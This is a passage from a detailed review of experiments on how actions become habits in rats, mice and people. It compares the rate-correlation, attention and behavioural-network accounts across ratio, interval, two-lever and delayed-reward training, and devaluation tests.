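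The rate-correlation theory has difficulty explaining the comparison between tones with and without guaranteed pellets. The model uses a single record for the whole session, so a pellet in every tone should strengthen the correlation and produce more goal-directed control, but the group that received those pellets developed a habit.

Surprise can also undo a habit. In experiments by Bouton and others in 2020, rats trained extensively on a random interval schedule did not press less after acquiring an aversion to their usual pellet. The aversion did reduce pressing if pressing had produced a new and unexpected kind of pellet in the last training session, or if the rats ate an irrelevant food for half an hour just before the test. Satiety tests always involve a meal beforehand, which might itself bring a habit back under goal-directed control, so studies that use only satiety may miss some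 habits. This problem explains neither DeRusso's result nor Garr's, because DeRusso's random-interval mice failed a satiety test despite the meal, and Garr's rats with one reward per press also passed an illness test.

Control remains goal-directed on fixed intervals, even though food arrives at the most predictable times. Whether this conflicts with the attention account depends on what the animal predicts. A mouse on a fixed interval can predict when food is due, but only by keeping track of time and adjusting its pressing, which might keep its attention on what it is doing. *Sustaining temporal attention prevents habit expression during operant learning in rats* (2020) draws a similar connection. On a random interval, the mouse can't time its presses, but it can rely on food to come in this chamber if it keeps pressing. This reading is plausible, but without an independent measure of attention,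 one can fit it to either result after the fact.

The attention account also needs an addition to explain why ratio and interval schedules differ, since the chamber reliably predicts food on both. Changes in pressing hardly affect the rate of food on an interval schedule, so perhaps the rate is steadier and food becomes easier to predict from the chamber alone. The account would then be close to the rate-correlation theory, but with a different reason for the same effect.

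### Practice as a cause in its own right

Long before these experiments, the standard view was that practice alone could turn an action into a habit. The classic evidence comes from Christopher Adams (1982), who trained rats to press a lever and rewarded every press with a sucrose pellet. An aversion to the pellets reduced pressing in rats trained for 100 rewarded presses, but not in rats trained for 500. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) cites a long series of replications.

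Adams's experiment is hard for the rate-correlation theory to explain. When every press earns a pellet, a period with more presses contains equally many more pellets, so the correlation is 1 however fast the rat presses. It becomes undefined only if all the samples in memory contain the same number of presses. Unless Adams's overtrained rats were that regular, the theory predicts that they would have remained goal-directed, as Garr's rats did in 2021 when every press was also rewarded. Adams's result instead supports practice as an independent cause. Nobody has explained why the two laboratories found opposite effects.

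Results from other rodent studies are also mixed. Nelson's rats and the head-fixed mice of Manusky and colleagues were no longer sensitive to devaluation after longer training. Bar Or and Klavir (2021), in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, found that extensive practice made an action habitual in mice even with two levers and two rewards. But Bouton's rats were still goal-directed after 66 sessions with an unreliable tone, and Garr's became more goal-directed with practice. More training often produces habits in rodents, but it isn't sufficient on its own, and the conditions under which rewards come can even reverse its effect.

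The effect of practice has been difficult to find in people. The main positive result came from Elizabeth Tricomi and co-workers in 2009. Abstract pictures on a screen signalled which key would earn M&Ms and which would earn Fritos corn chips. One group trained for a single session and the other for six sessions over three days. Participants then ate their fill of one food before a test without rewards. The single-session group responded less for the food they had just eaten, but the six-session group did not.

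Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported two failed attempts to replicate this result in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), along with three further failures using other tasks. Two of those tasks trained people to avoid something unpleasant. In the third, participants learned to respond for rewards and later had to stop responding for those they were told had lost their value. Extra training didn't make people less flexible in any of the five studies. De Wit and colleagues suspected that instructions about abstract rewards encourage people to think about their goals, which could override a habit. But that can't explain the two failed replications, which used real food.

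Four laboratories then ran a larger preregistered study, which Eva Pool and colleagues published in 2022, and again found no overall effect of the amount of training on habits. In an exploratory analysis, people low in the emotional component of stress seemed to start out goal-directed and become more habitual with training, whereas people high in it already seemed habitual after moderate training. If that pattern is real, averaging everyone together would hide it. But the researchers found it after the planned analysis had shown no effect, so it needs a study designed to test it.

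Practice does have a measurable effect when people must respond quickly. *The evaluation of devaluation* describes an experiment by David Luque and co-workers in which people took longer to respond correctly when an outcome had lost its value than when it had not. This delay grew with training, but the researchers could detect it only under time pressure. As in Hardwick's experiment with swapped keys, practice seems to have prepared a response that people could still overrule if they had time. The ordinary human tests may therefore miss a habit that people override. Rats and mice also have minutes in which to press or not, yet extended training often makes them fail the test. It remains unclear whether this reflects a difference between species or the much smaller amounts of practice that people get in a laboratory.

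### Habit as a change in a network of behaviours

All these explanations treat lever pressing largely in isolation. *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* (Yamada and Toda, 2023) instead models everything a rat does in the chamber, such as sniffing, grooming, walking and pressing. Each activity is a node in a network, and the links are the transitions the rat can make. The simulated rat chooses an activity according to the value of its reward, which is 1 for pressing and 0.001 for anything else, and then takes the shortest path to it through the network.

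During training, the simulated rat uses a standard model-free rule to learn a value for each transition from one activity to the next, and more valuable transitions are more likely to become links in the network. For example, if moving from grooming to pressing often leads to reward, a link will probably form between them. When enough activities link to pressing, it becomes a hub, and the shortest path between two other activities often runs through it.

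Devaluation then sets the pellet's value to 0. The rat no longer chooses pressing as its goal, but it may still press on the way from sniffing to grooming. Pressing therefore survives devaluation without a separate habit system, while the rat pursues a goal other than the pellet.

Interval schedules create this hub because they favour presses that follow long pauses, when the rat has usually been doing something else. They therefore strengthen transitions from other activities to pressing. On a ratio schedule, a press that follows another press is just as likely to be rewarded as any other, so the rat mostly learns to go on pressing. In the simulations, interval training produced more resistance to devaluation than ratio training, and resistance grew with practice on both. The same reasoning can also fit the results from DeRusso's mice, because presses near the end of a fixed interval come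 in quick succession, and the rewarded one usually follows another press.

It is hard to see why a real rat would need to press a lever to get from sniffing to grooming. The idea is more plausible for movements that share a place or posture, such as walking past the lever to reach the food tray. Video recordings could test the model. A shortest path never visits the same node twice, so pressing after devaluation should consist mostly of single presses between other activities. If interval-trained rats still press in long bursts for a devalued food, the model is wrong about what they are doing.

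### Swapping the order of ratio and interval requirements

Yamada and Toda proposed an experiment to separate their model from the rate-correlation theory, but as of 2023 nobody had run it with a devaluation test. It uses tandem schedules, in which the animal must meet two requirements in a fixed order, with no signal when the requirement changes. In a tandem VR VI schedule, the rat first makes a varying number of presses, and then a short interval must pass before the next press earns a reward. In a tandem VI VR schedule, a long interval comes first, and the rat must then make a few more presses.

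The order of the two requirements matters because the first, longer one largely determines how much extra pressing increases the rate of food, and the last one determines which pauses come just before food. With a VR 30 followed by a VI 5 s, a rat that presses 30 times a minute earns a pellet about every 67 seconds, and doubling its speed cuts this to 36 seconds. But a pause near the end makes the next press more likely to produce food. With a VI 60 s followed by a VR 3, the same rat earns a pellet about every 68 seconds. Doubling its speed cuts this only to 64 seconds, and pausing near the end doesn't make the next press more likely to produce food. Pigeons in a 1984 experiment by Peele and others pecked faster when the ratio came last, but the experimenters measured only the speed of pecking.

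At 30 presses a minute, the average wait from a press to the next pellet is just over 60 seconds on both schedules. DeRusso's measure therefore predicts little difference between them if their reward rates are equal. Yamada and Toda expect a contiguity theory to make the same prediction as their model, but they are referring to how closely presses bunch together just before a pellet rather than the average wait.

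| Proposed cause of habit | Tandem VR VI | Tandem VI VR |
|---|---|---|
| Weak rate correlation | Goal-directed | Habitual |
| Rewarded transitions from other activities | Habitual | Goal-directed |
| Long average wait from press to pellet | About the same as VI VR | About the same as VR VI |
| Lapse of attention to a predictable reward | About the same, if food is equally predictable | About the same, if food is equally predictable |
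| Practice alone | Habitual after enough rewards | Habitual after the same number |

The experiment would need one lever, one food, and yoking to keep the rates of reward equal. It should also include devaluation tests after short and long training, with separate animals in each test. A single early test couldn't distinguish rats that had formed a habit from rats that, like some of Garr's, had not yet learned what pressing the lever produced.

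## Why training with two actions protects goal-directed control

Most of the experiments described so far gave the animal one lever. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods usually stay sensitive to devaluation, even after enough interval training to make a single action habitual. Colwill and Rescorla reported this in 1985 and 1988 with rats that had learned the two actions in separate sessions. By 1988 they had concluded that the action-outcome association becomes more important as training continues, whereas Adams had found the opposite with one lever.

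The surroundings seem to matter too. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* notes that rats can form a habit for just one of two actions if they learn and perform each action in its own distinctive chamber. The rats that stayed goal-directed had learned both actions in the same chamber.

### Two levers against one

Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) compared the two kinds of training in an experiment that Perez and Dickinson describe. Hungry rats in the choice group could press either of two levers, one for grain pellets and the other for a sugar solution, each on its own RI 60 s schedule. Rats in the other group had a single lever, which earned one of these foods on the same schedule, while the other food arrived free at the same average rate. After 20 sessions, they gave the rats an aversion to one of the foods and tested their lever pressing without delivering any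 food. The choice group pressed less on the lever that had earned the food they now disliked. In the single-lever group, pressing did not depend on whether the aversion was to the earned food or the free one.

Both groups had eaten both foods throughout training, so contact with two foods can't explain the result. Having a second lever at the test can't explain it either, because the choice-trained rats were just as sensitive when only one lever was present. The comparison between foods also controlled for general effects of illness, as in Adams and Dickinson's experiment. The choice group pressed each lever more slowly, but this probably mattered little, because extra presses earn almost nothing on an RI 60 s schedule.

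The experiment does not show whether rats treat earned food differently from free food. If they do, the single-lever rats may not have had two outcomes in the relevant sense. Alternatively, as Crimmins and colleagues suggested for degradation experiments, each lever in the choice group may have become a signal for its food, whereas the single lever was present when either food arrived. A choice experiment with their two-way lever would test this second explanation.

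### How switching keeps up the correlation

The rate-correlation theory predicts that long training on a single interval schedule produces a habit. With two levers, however, the rat has to leave one to press the other. While it presses the sugar lever, its memory records periods with neither grain-lever presses nor grain. When it returns to the grain lever, both resume. Across its memory, pressing the grain lever therefore stays correlated with getting grain, however long training lasts.

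Perez and Dickinson found in the original data that the rats had switched levers about every 10 seconds, so they gave their simulated rats a one-in-ten chance of switching each second. In the simulation, the choice-trained rats kept a higher goal-directed strength than the single-lever rats, even after habit strength had stopped growing.

The size of this effect depends on how long the rat stays at each lever. Suppose a rat presses 30 times a minute at whichever lever it is using, and both RI 60 s schedules keep running while it is away. If it alternates between the levers every minute, the correlation for each lever is around 0.3. If it switches every 10 seconds on average, the correlation falls below 0.1, which is still higher than the near-zero correlation with a single lever but a weak basis for strong goal-directed control. The correlation falls because most 20-second samples then include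 time at both levers, and because any food that became available during an absence is waiting when the rat returns, so even a brief visit may earn a pellet. Under the theory, rats that stay longer at each lever should be more sensitive to devaluation. An experimenter could encourage longer stays by withholding food for a few seconds after each switch.

### Why the foods should have to differ

The explanation works only if the levers earn different foods. If both earn grain, grain keeps arriving while the rat is at the other lever, so the rat gets no more grain than usual while pressing either one. It would lose about half its food if it gave up one lever permanently, but it can't learn this from a few minutes of frequent switching. The theory therefore predicts that training with two levers and one food will produce habits.

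The second experiment in a 2004 paper by Peter Holland supports this prediction. Two groups of rats learned two actions on interval schedules. In one group each action earned a different food, while in the other both actions earned the same food. After extended training, only the rats trained with two foods were sensitive to devaluation.

Holland explained the result differently. Early in training, a rat remembers its food in detail, including the taste. If it only ever earns one food, it can later rely on a vaguer memory of something good, and an aversion to the taste would not affect pressing that depends on that memory. Having two foods keeps the taste relevant. Kosaki and Dickinson's single-lever rats count against this idea, because they also ate two foods and still formed habits. Holland could reply only that free food, unlike earned food, doesn't keep such details in memory.

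Yamada and Toda report that their network model also reproduces the effect of choice. Presumably, when a second lever is also rewarded, some links that would otherwise lead to the first lever lead to the second instead. But the model learns how much reward each transition brings, not which food, so it does not obviously explain Holland's result.

### Two levers without a choice

Ting Hu, Kosaki and colleagues, in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, tested whether rats need to choose between two levers for their goal-directed control to be protected. They gave rats two levers, one at a time. In their first experiment, each lever was available for five minutes, three times a session, with a one-minute gap between turns. One lever delivered pellets and the other a vanilla-flavoured sugar solution. Both levers were on a VI 15 s schedule for 12 rats, and on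 a schedule that lengthened in steps to VI 90 s for the other 12. After 15 sessions, the rats on the rich schedule had earned about 1,400 rewards from the two levers together, and those on the lean schedule about 470.

The lean group pressed less for the food they had learned to dislike (p < 0.01), so rats can stay goal-directed without ever choosing between levers. The rich group showed no significant difference (p = 0.64). The evidence that the groups differed is weaker, because a direct comparison of their devaluation effects was not significant (p = 0.09).

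The rich group had earned three times as many rewards as the lean group, so the second experiment reversed that difference. Turns lasted about one minute on VI 15 s and 24 minutes on VI 90 s, so the rich group earned about 470 rewards and the lean group about 1,400. Devaluation now reduced pressing overall (p = 0.004), and the groups did not differ detectably. Across the two experiments, habits appeared only when rats earned many rewards at a high rate.

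In the third experiment, both levers earned the same pellets, one on VI 15 s and the other on VI 90 s. Each rat earned about 235 pellets from the rich lever and 700 from the lean one. Rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed both levers less than rats without one (p < 0.001 for each lever), although Holland's result suggests that this training should have produced habits. Hu and colleagues suggest that the different schedules helped the rats keep the two levers apart, whereas Holland's two actions were rewarded on the same schedule.

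That could let the correlation account explain the result for the rich lever, because pellets came about six times as often while it was present, but the same difference makes the result for the lean lever harder to explain. In any stretch of memory that includes turns with both levers, pressing the lean one went with fewer pellets, so the correlation should have been zero or even negative, yet the rats still pressed it less after devaluation.

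The first two experiments are also awkward for the theory. Its 400-second memory can still pick up a correlation with five-minute turns, because any 400-second stretch includes time when a given lever was absent. But the correlation should then have been stronger in the rich group, where food came more reliably whenever its lever was present, and this was the group that formed habits. During a 24-minute turn, the memory would mostly contain one lever, so the correlation should usually have been close to zero, yet the rats trained this way stayed goal-directed.

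Hu and colleagues conclude that the theory needs a larger memory that can combine separate episodes in the same surroundings. Colwill and Rescorla's experiments also require such a memory, because each action had its own session. A memory that didn't extend from one chamber to another would also explain why rats can form a habit for one action when each action has its own chamber.

In the third experiment, devaluation reduced pressing on the rich lever more than on the lean one when rats with the aversion were compared with rats without it. Yet relative to their training rates, rats with the aversion still pressed the rich lever more than the lean one. They had all stopped eating the pellets by the end of the aversion treatment, so a leftover liking for them can't be the reason. Hu and colleagues propose that rich interval schedules strengthen both goal-directed control and habit faster than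 lean ones. If the two add together, as Perez and Dickinson assume, devaluation removes a larger goal-directed part of the pressing on the rich lever and leaves a larger habit. Hu and colleagues admit that this is speculative.

### When signals decide which lever to press

Having two levers doesn't always prevent habits. In *Stimulus control of habits*, Turner and Balleine left both levers in the chamber and used two combinations of sound and light to signal which one would produce a reward. Both levers earned the same sucrose pellets. After only six sessions on interval schedules, pressing was insensitive to devaluation.

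In a second experiment, one signal became unreliable for the last three sessions, with pellets available during only half of its presentations. The aversion reduced pressing of the correct lever during that signal (p = 0.01), but not during the reliable one. The same rats therefore had one goal-directed action and one habit, both earning the same food.

Besides the signals, the use of a single food could have contributed to these habits. Colwill and Rescorla had earlier combined signals with two foods. During one signal, each of two actions earned a different food, and during the other signal the foods were swapped. After the rats acquired an aversion to one food, they used the signals to choose the action that had earned the food they still liked. But different outcomes don't guarantee goal-directed control. Hu and colleagues cite a 2020 report by Vandaele and co-workers of a habitual preference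 for a non-drug reward over a drug.

### Choice, distinct outcomes and varied behaviour

Training with two actions can differ from training with one in at least three ways. The animal may have a choice, its actions may earn different outcomes, and it starts and stops each action more often. The main experiments combine these features in different ways.

| Training | Free choice between levers or actions | Actions earn different foods | Each action starts and stops | Sensitive to devaluation |
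|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levers, two foods (Kosaki and Dickinson) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One lever, second food free (Kosaki and Dickinson) | No | No | Less | No |
| Two actions, one food (Holland) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Alternating levers, two foods, VI 90 s | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternating levers, two foods, VI 15 s, 470 rewards | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternating levers, two foods, VI 15 s, 1,400 rewards | No | Yes | Yes | No |
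| Alternating levers, one food, different schedules | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Signalled levers, one food, reliable signal | Signal decides | No | Yes | No |
| Signalled levers, one food, unreliable signal | Signal decides | No | Yes | Yes |

Training with alternating levers shows that free choice isn't necessary, but it might still help. Kosaki and Dickinson's experiment can't show whether it does, because their choice group also switched between actions, which the single-lever group couldn't do. Yoking pairs of rats could separate the effect of choosing from that of switching. One rat would switch freely between levers, and each switch would change which lever was available to its partner. If both rats remained equally sensitive to devaluation, free choice would have added no protection.

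The main evidence that distinct outcomes protect goal-directed control is Holland's experiment, which varied the number of foods and kept the rest of the training the same. But some rats trained with only one food also stayed goal-directed, when the levers delivered food on different schedules or a signal was unreliable. Perhaps different foods help because they give the rat a reason to keep track of what each action produces, and other features of training can sometimes do the same.

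Varied behaviour is not enough to keep actions goal-directed, since pressing started and stopped in several conditions that produced habits. Bouton describes a version with a single lever, which entered the chamber and withdrew as soon as the fifth press earned a pellet. The rats could press and earn food only while the lever was present, so the correlation between pressing and food should have been strong. They still formed a habit after extended training.

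A second action may also protect goal-directed control by bringing unexpected food. Bouton reviews experiments by Trask and co-workers in which rats practised one action extensively in one chamber and, near the end of training, had sessions with a new action in another. The old action became sensitive to devaluation, although it was a habit in rats without these sessions. Free food in the other chamber had the same effect, so the new action was unnecessary. This explanation fits Kosaki and Dickinson's results less well. Their single-lever rats also received free food and still formed habits, perhaps because the food had come throughout training and no longer surprised them.

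## Delayed rewards and the growth of habit

In nearly all the experiments described so far, food arrived as soon as a press had earned it. An experimenter can instead deliver each pellet a fixed time after the press that earned it. Every pellet still depends on a press, and pressing faster still earns more food, so the delay reduces only contiguity. Adding a delay therefore tests the effect of contiguity more directly than comparing fixed and random intervals.

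### What delay does to learning

Dickinson, Watt and Griffiths (1992), in *Free-operant Acquisition with Delayed Reinforcement*, trained hungry rats on a schedule in which the first press in each second earned food after a fixed delay. The rats learned to press with delays of up to 32 seconds. With a 64-second delay, they pressed no more than yoked rats that received food regardless of what they did. The yoked rats controlled for the few presses that a hungry, restless rat might make without having learned to press for food.

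However, rats could learn with a 64-second delay if they first spent time in the chamber with the lever withdrawn. Rats that did this before every session pressed more than their yoked controls. The rats given this exposure can't have learned about pressing while the lever was absent, so it probably changed what they had learned about the chamber.

Much shorter delays affect people. In *Instrumental judgment and performance under variations in action-outcome contingency and contiguity*, Shanks and Dickinson (1991) gave 24 people a series of two-minute problems in which pressing the space bar could make a triangle on a screen light up. Each press had a 0.75 chance of causing a flash, either immediately or after two or four seconds. After each problem, the computer replayed the same pattern of flashes regardless of what the person did. Half the participants rated how far pressing caused the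 flashes. The other half played for points, gaining three for each flash and losing one for each press.

Ratings fell as the delay grew, but even at four seconds they were higher than in the replay. The people playing for points pressed more than in the replay only when the flash was immediate. Yet a press earned 0.75 × 3 − 1 = 1.25 points on average at every delay, so pressing less earned them fewer points. Shanks and Dickinson suggest that these people may still have believed that pressing had a weak effect. A press gained points on average only if it raised the chance of a flash by more than a third, so someone who thought the effect was smaller had no reason to press.

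Even a delayed outcome can come soon after a press. In the four-second condition, flashes came an average of 2.3 to 2.7 seconds after the most recent press, because people kept pressing while they waited. A rat that presses steadily for delayed food will sometimes get a pellet just after a press that didn't earn it. By Thorndike's law of effect, that pellet would still strengthen pressing. These accidental pairings could therefore sustain a habit even if the rat never learned which presses produced food.

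### A 20-second delay in rats

Urcelay and Jonkman (2019), in *Delayed rewards facilitate habit formation*, tested whether delay also affects sensitivity to devaluation. In their first experiment, each rat learned to press a different lever in each of two chambers. Every press earned a pellet, immediately in one chamber and after 20 seconds in the other. The pellets were sucrose in one chamber and chocolate-flavoured in the other, and the researchers varied which food was delayed. After six days of training, the rats ate their fill of one food before tests in which pressing earned nothing.

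Devaluation reduced pressing on the lever that had produced immediate food, but not on the lever that had produced delayed food. Because the experiment compared each rat with itself, differences between animals can't explain the result. Training the levers in separate chambers may have been important, since learning two actions for two foods in the same chamber tends to keep both actions goal-directed.

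In the second experiment, all the food came after a 20-second delay, but some rats spent time in the chamber just before each session, with no lever and no food. These rats remained sensitive to devaluation. A similar treatment had helped rats learn with a 64-second delay.

### A five-second delay in people

Perez and Urcelay (2025), in *Delayed rewards weaken human goal directed actions*, ran a similar test with 290 people in three experiments. Participants played stockbrokers who could press one key to buy shares in Globex and another to buy shares in Initech. They traded in Paris and London, for two blocks of two minutes in each city. In one city, a message naming the company appeared immediately after each purchase, and in the other it appeared five seconds later. Participants then learned that one company had crashed while the other was doing better, and kept trading in both cities without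 any messages.

In all three experiments, people pressed faster during training in the city with immediate messages. In the devaluation test, the effect of delay on sensitivity to the crash was in the expected direction each time, but not significant in any single experiment (p = 0.062, 0.151 and 0.098). It was significant in the combined data (p = 0.018), where people favoured the healthier company in the immediate city (p = 0.004) but showed no preference in the delayed city (p = 0.87).

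The third experiment matters most because Perez and Urcelay had preregistered it as a replication and recruited 198 people to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect. The planned analysis did not detect it, and participants showed no overall sensitivity to the crash (p = 0.72). A different statistical model, which allowed for differences between individuals, found a significant effect of delay in the first and third experiments, but the researchers chose that model after looking at the data. The study therefore gives some support to the idea that delay weakens goal-directed control in people, but the rat experiments are stronger evidence.

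In the last two experiments, participants also reported which key had bought shares in which company. Scores for each city could range from 0 to 2, and averaged 1.24 in the city with immediate messages and 0.96 in the city with delayed ones (p = 0.002). If people were choosing between two companies for each key, guessing would give an average of 1. As a group, they may therefore have learned almost nothing about what each key did in the delayed city. People who don't know which key buys the failing company can't avoid it, so their insensitivity is not necessarily a habit.

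However, these scores did not predict how strongly people reacted to the crash. This is puzzling, because someone who knew what the keys did should have reacted correctly, and someone who had them reversed should have bought more of the failing company. Perez and Urcelay propose that delay weakens an underlying link between action and outcome, and that this affects both reported knowledge and behaviour. Alternatively, the few questions at the end of the online task may have measured knowledge poorly.

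### Where the delayed outcome falls in memory

Perez and Dickinson explain that delay matters in the rate-correlation theory because memory divides time into 20-second samples. If the delay is 16 seconds, a press three seconds into a sample produces a pellet at second 19, in the same sample. A press five seconds in produces its pellet at second 21, in the next sample. With this delay, only presses in the first four seconds of a sample fall in the same sample as their pellets, and no presses do if the delay is 20 seconds or more.

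If every press earns a pellet and presses are scattered at random in time, the correlation is easy to work out. It equals the share of presses that fall in the same sample as their pellets:

r = (T − d)/T

where T is the length of a sample and d is the delay, provided that d is no longer than T. With 20-second samples, r is 1 for immediate food, 0.75 for a five-second delay, 0.2 for a 16-second delay and 0 for a 20-second delay. This matches the rats' loss of sensitivity to devaluation with a 20-second delay.

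However, the match depends on the length of the samples, which hardly affects the correlation when food is immediate but affects it greatly when food is delayed. With a 20-second delay, 60-second samples would give a correlation of 0.67, and the rats should have remained fairly sensitive to devaluation. Testing several delays could therefore show how long the samples are, whereas experiments with immediate food can't.

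The human results don't fit 20-second samples very well. A five-second delay should have reduced the correlation by only a quarter, but in the combined data it removed almost all of the preference for the healthier company. People may use shorter samples, or the estimates may be too imprecise. The formula also gives no correlation at 32 seconds, but rats can still learn with that delay. The pattern of pressing could explain this. If a rat presses for several minutes and then rests for several minutes, delayed pellets still arrive mostly in samples with many presses.

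### When the chamber takes the credit

In the context-competition account, the rat credits the chamber with food that its press produced. By the time a delayed pellet arrives, only a fading memory of the press remains, whereas the chamber is still there. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the press and the chamber share the prediction error the pellet causes, and most of it goes to the chamber. Time in the chamber without food weakens the rat's expectation of food there, so the next pellet is more surprising and more of the credit goes to the press.

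Dickinson, Watt and Varga (1996), in *Context Conditioning and Free-operant Acquisition under Delayed Reinforcement*, tested this account with food delayed by 32 seconds. Exposure to the chamber without the lever again helped rats learn to press, but it helped less if free food arrived during the exposure, as expected if the free food had restored the chamber's link with food. In a second experiment, rats learned better when a brief sound signalled the free food than when it came unannounced, presumably because they associated the free food with the sound rather than the chamber. A third experiment confirmed the effect within individual rats, which learned to press different levers in two chambers, one of which also delivered free food.

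The rate-correlation theory can also explain some of these results. Perez and Urcelay argue that extinguishing the context makes the experienced correlation positive again. The equations contain no term for the context, but exposure to it just before a session could have this effect by adding empty samples, with neither presses nor pellets, to the rat's memory. If half the samples in memory were empty and the rest averaged two presses and two pellets, the correlation across the whole memory would be about 0.5, even if presses and pellets were unrelated within the session. Free food during the exposure would lower the correlation because some samples would then contain pellets but no presses.

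The benefit of signalling the free food is harder to explain with the theory, as it was with Hammond and Weinberg's rats, because a signal doesn't change the correlation. Context competition explains the benefit more easily. However, these experiments measured only how well rats learned to press, not whether their pressing was sensitive to devaluation.

Alternatively, delay might reduce the value of an outcome rather than the animal's knowledge of what produces it. Economists and reinforcement-learning researchers usually assume this when they discount later rewards. Perez and Urcelay reject this explanation because they think it predicts that a crash would affect purchases equally in both cities. But if delay had already halved the value of a share, a crash would have had less value left to remove. Two findings are better evidence against the explanation. Delay reduced what people could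 report about the keys, and rats recovered their sensitivity after time in an empty chamber, though that time shouldn't make a pellet 20 seconds away more valuable.

The delay in the human task could also have confused participants in a simpler way. Someone who switched from the Globex key to the Initech key in the delayed city would keep seeing messages about Globex for up to five seconds, and could easily learn the wrong connection between keys and messages. This can't explain the result in rats, which had only one lever and one food in each chamber.

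### Signals during the delay

A signal between an action and its delayed outcome often helps learning. In Critchfield and Lattal (1993), *Acquisition of a spatially defined operant with delayed reinforcement*, rats learned a new response even though food came 30 seconds later. A tone immediately after the response sped up learning but wasn't necessary for it.

Alcalá, Kirkden and colleagues (2022) found in *Temporal contiguity determines overshadowing and potentiation of human Action-Outcome performance* that the effect of a signal between an action and its outcome depends on the length of the delay. They had 81 students play a game in which pressing the space bar fired at invading mushrooms and caused explosions two or six seconds later. In some conditions, the sky turned grey for half a second, starting 1.5 seconds after the press. With the six-second delay, this signal raised the average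 causal rating from 45 to 57 out of 100 and increased pressing. With the two-second delay, it slightly reduced pressing and left the ratings unchanged.

Standard theories of competition predict that a signal should always reduce the credit given to the action, because the signal also predicts the outcome. The result with the longer delay contradicts this. Alcalá and colleagues suggest that when events are further apart, people treat the action and the signal as a single unit, so learning about one benefits the other. Their second experiment used only six-second delays and varied when the signal came. The average rating was 31 without a signal, 48 with one at the beginning of the delay and 37 with one at the end. Pressing increased only when the signal came at the beginning.

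A signal can increase pressing without increasing goal-directed control. A tone that reliably comes before food may become rewarding itself, and because it immediately follows the press, it could strengthen a habit. The higher causal ratings suggest that signals also improve knowledge of the outcome, at least in people. Repeating the rat experiment with a tone after each press would test whether the same is true of rats. If the tone helps the rat connect pressing with food, devaluing the food should reduce pressing despite the 20-second delay.

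### Slow learning or habit

Delay slows learning, so rats that failed the devaluation test after six days may not yet have learned what their presses earned, rather than having formed a habit. The recovery after time in the empty chamber doesn't show which explanation is right, because the same treatment also helps rats learn when food is delayed.

Learning to press the correct lever doesn't rule out habit. In *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement*, delays slowed rats' learning when every press earned food, but all the groups learned to distinguish the rewarded lever from an unrewarded one. A rat could do this because it knew which lever brought food, or because the delayed food had strengthened only the response that earned it.

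Devaluation tests after different amounts of training would help distinguish the two possibilities. If delay only slows learning, rats should fail the test at first and pass after more training, as some of Garr's rats did on interval schedules. If delay speeds up habit formation, they should pass at first but start failing after less training than rats that get their food immediately. The groups would need to earn equal numbers of pellets before each test, because rats press more slowly for delayed food.

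## What people do and believe under ratio and interval schedules

Researchers can ask people, unlike rats, how strongly they think an action causes its outcome. If people notice that extra pressing earns more on a ratio schedule than an interval schedule, they should rate pressing as more effective on the ratio schedule, and perhaps press faster too. Most human experiments on the two schedules have measured pressing, ratings or both. Few have devalued the outcome, although the claim that interval schedules produce habits depends on that test.

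### Ratings and pressing in an investment game

Reed (2001), in *Human response rates and causality judgments on schedules of reinforcement*, had people play a game in which each response was an investment that might bring a return. They also judged how effectively investing caused the returns. In the first experiment, the interval schedule used the times between returns on a variable ratio schedule, so returns could come at about the same rate on both. Reed (2001), in *Schedules of reinforcement as determinants of human causality judgments and response rates*, instead matched the probability that a response would bring a return. Under both kinds of matching, people responded faster and gave higher causal ratings on the ratio schedule.

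The result with matched reward rates is more surprising. People pressed more slowly on the interval schedule, so each press was more likely to be rewarded, as in the rate-matched half of the 1983 rat experiment. Yet they thought their investing was less effective on that schedule. ΔP calculated per press can't explain this, because it is higher on the interval schedule.

Dack, McHugh and Reed (2009), in *Generalisation of causal efficacy judgments after evaluative learning*, found a similar mismatch on a schedule that reinforces only fast responding. People gave it higher causal ratings than a schedule that reinforces slow responding or an ordinary interval schedule, although each response was less likely to be reinforced.

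### Two dispensers with the same chance of reward

People might press slowly on an interval schedule simply because it rewards long pauses. In *Human instrumental performance in ratio and interval contingencies*, Perez, Zhukovsky and colleagues (2016) removed this reward for pausing by using the regulated-probability interval schedule. Their 36 participants pressed the space bar to put coins into pictured dispensers, which sometimes returned M&Ms.

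Half the participants began with three minutes at a regulated dispenser, which was designed to give a reward every 30 seconds. The computer then set the chance of reward at a ratio dispenser to the share of their coins that had earned a reward. The other half began at a ratio dispenser, with a chance of reward taken from a partner's results. They then moved to a regulated dispenser designed to give rewards as often as the ratio one had. Both groups followed the same procedure with a second pair of dispensers, based on a 10-second interval. After six minutes at each of the four dispensers, participants could choose freely between two of them.

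During training, people pressed about 50 times a minute at every dispenser, with no significant differences. When they had to choose, they pressed more at the richer ratio dispenser than at the leaner one (p < 0.01). They also pressed more at the leaner ratio dispenser than at the regulated one (p = 0.02), although both had paid about one coin per twelve presses during training. Perez and colleagues suspect that people gave up too little to earn coins for it to affect how fast they pressed, until pressing at one dispenser meant losing time at another. Pérez and colleagues also found no detectable difference between rats' speeds on ratio and regulated schedules, but they did not give the rats a choice.

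Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, two actions with equal probabilities of reward should have equal strength, so people should have had no preference. Such theories can't explain the preference by appealing to the reward for pausing, because the computer fixed the chance of reward before the pause began. Perez and colleagues argue that Niv's model of response speed fails for the same reason. A learner could still discover that pressing faster lowers its later chances of reward, but it would have to consider several past pauses, not just the current one.

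The reward for pausing may not have disappeared completely. At the regulated dispenser with the 30-second interval, pauses before rewarded presses were 1.3 times as long as the average pause, compared with 1.0 times at the matching ratio dispenser. The difference was not significant (p = 0.27), but with so few participants it could be real.

The rate-correlation theory predicts both preferences. At 50 presses a minute, the formula for ratio schedules gives a correlation of about 0.22 at the richer ratio dispenser and 0.12 at the leaner one. The correlation should be close to zero at the regulated dispenser, because the computer set the chance of reward from only the last five presses, or about six seconds, so speeding up lowered the chance almost at once. A schedule based on the last 50 presses would have adjusted too slowly to do this. A correlation of 0.12 would be hard to detect in six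 minutes, but real people vary their speed more than the formula assumes, which would make it easier to notice.

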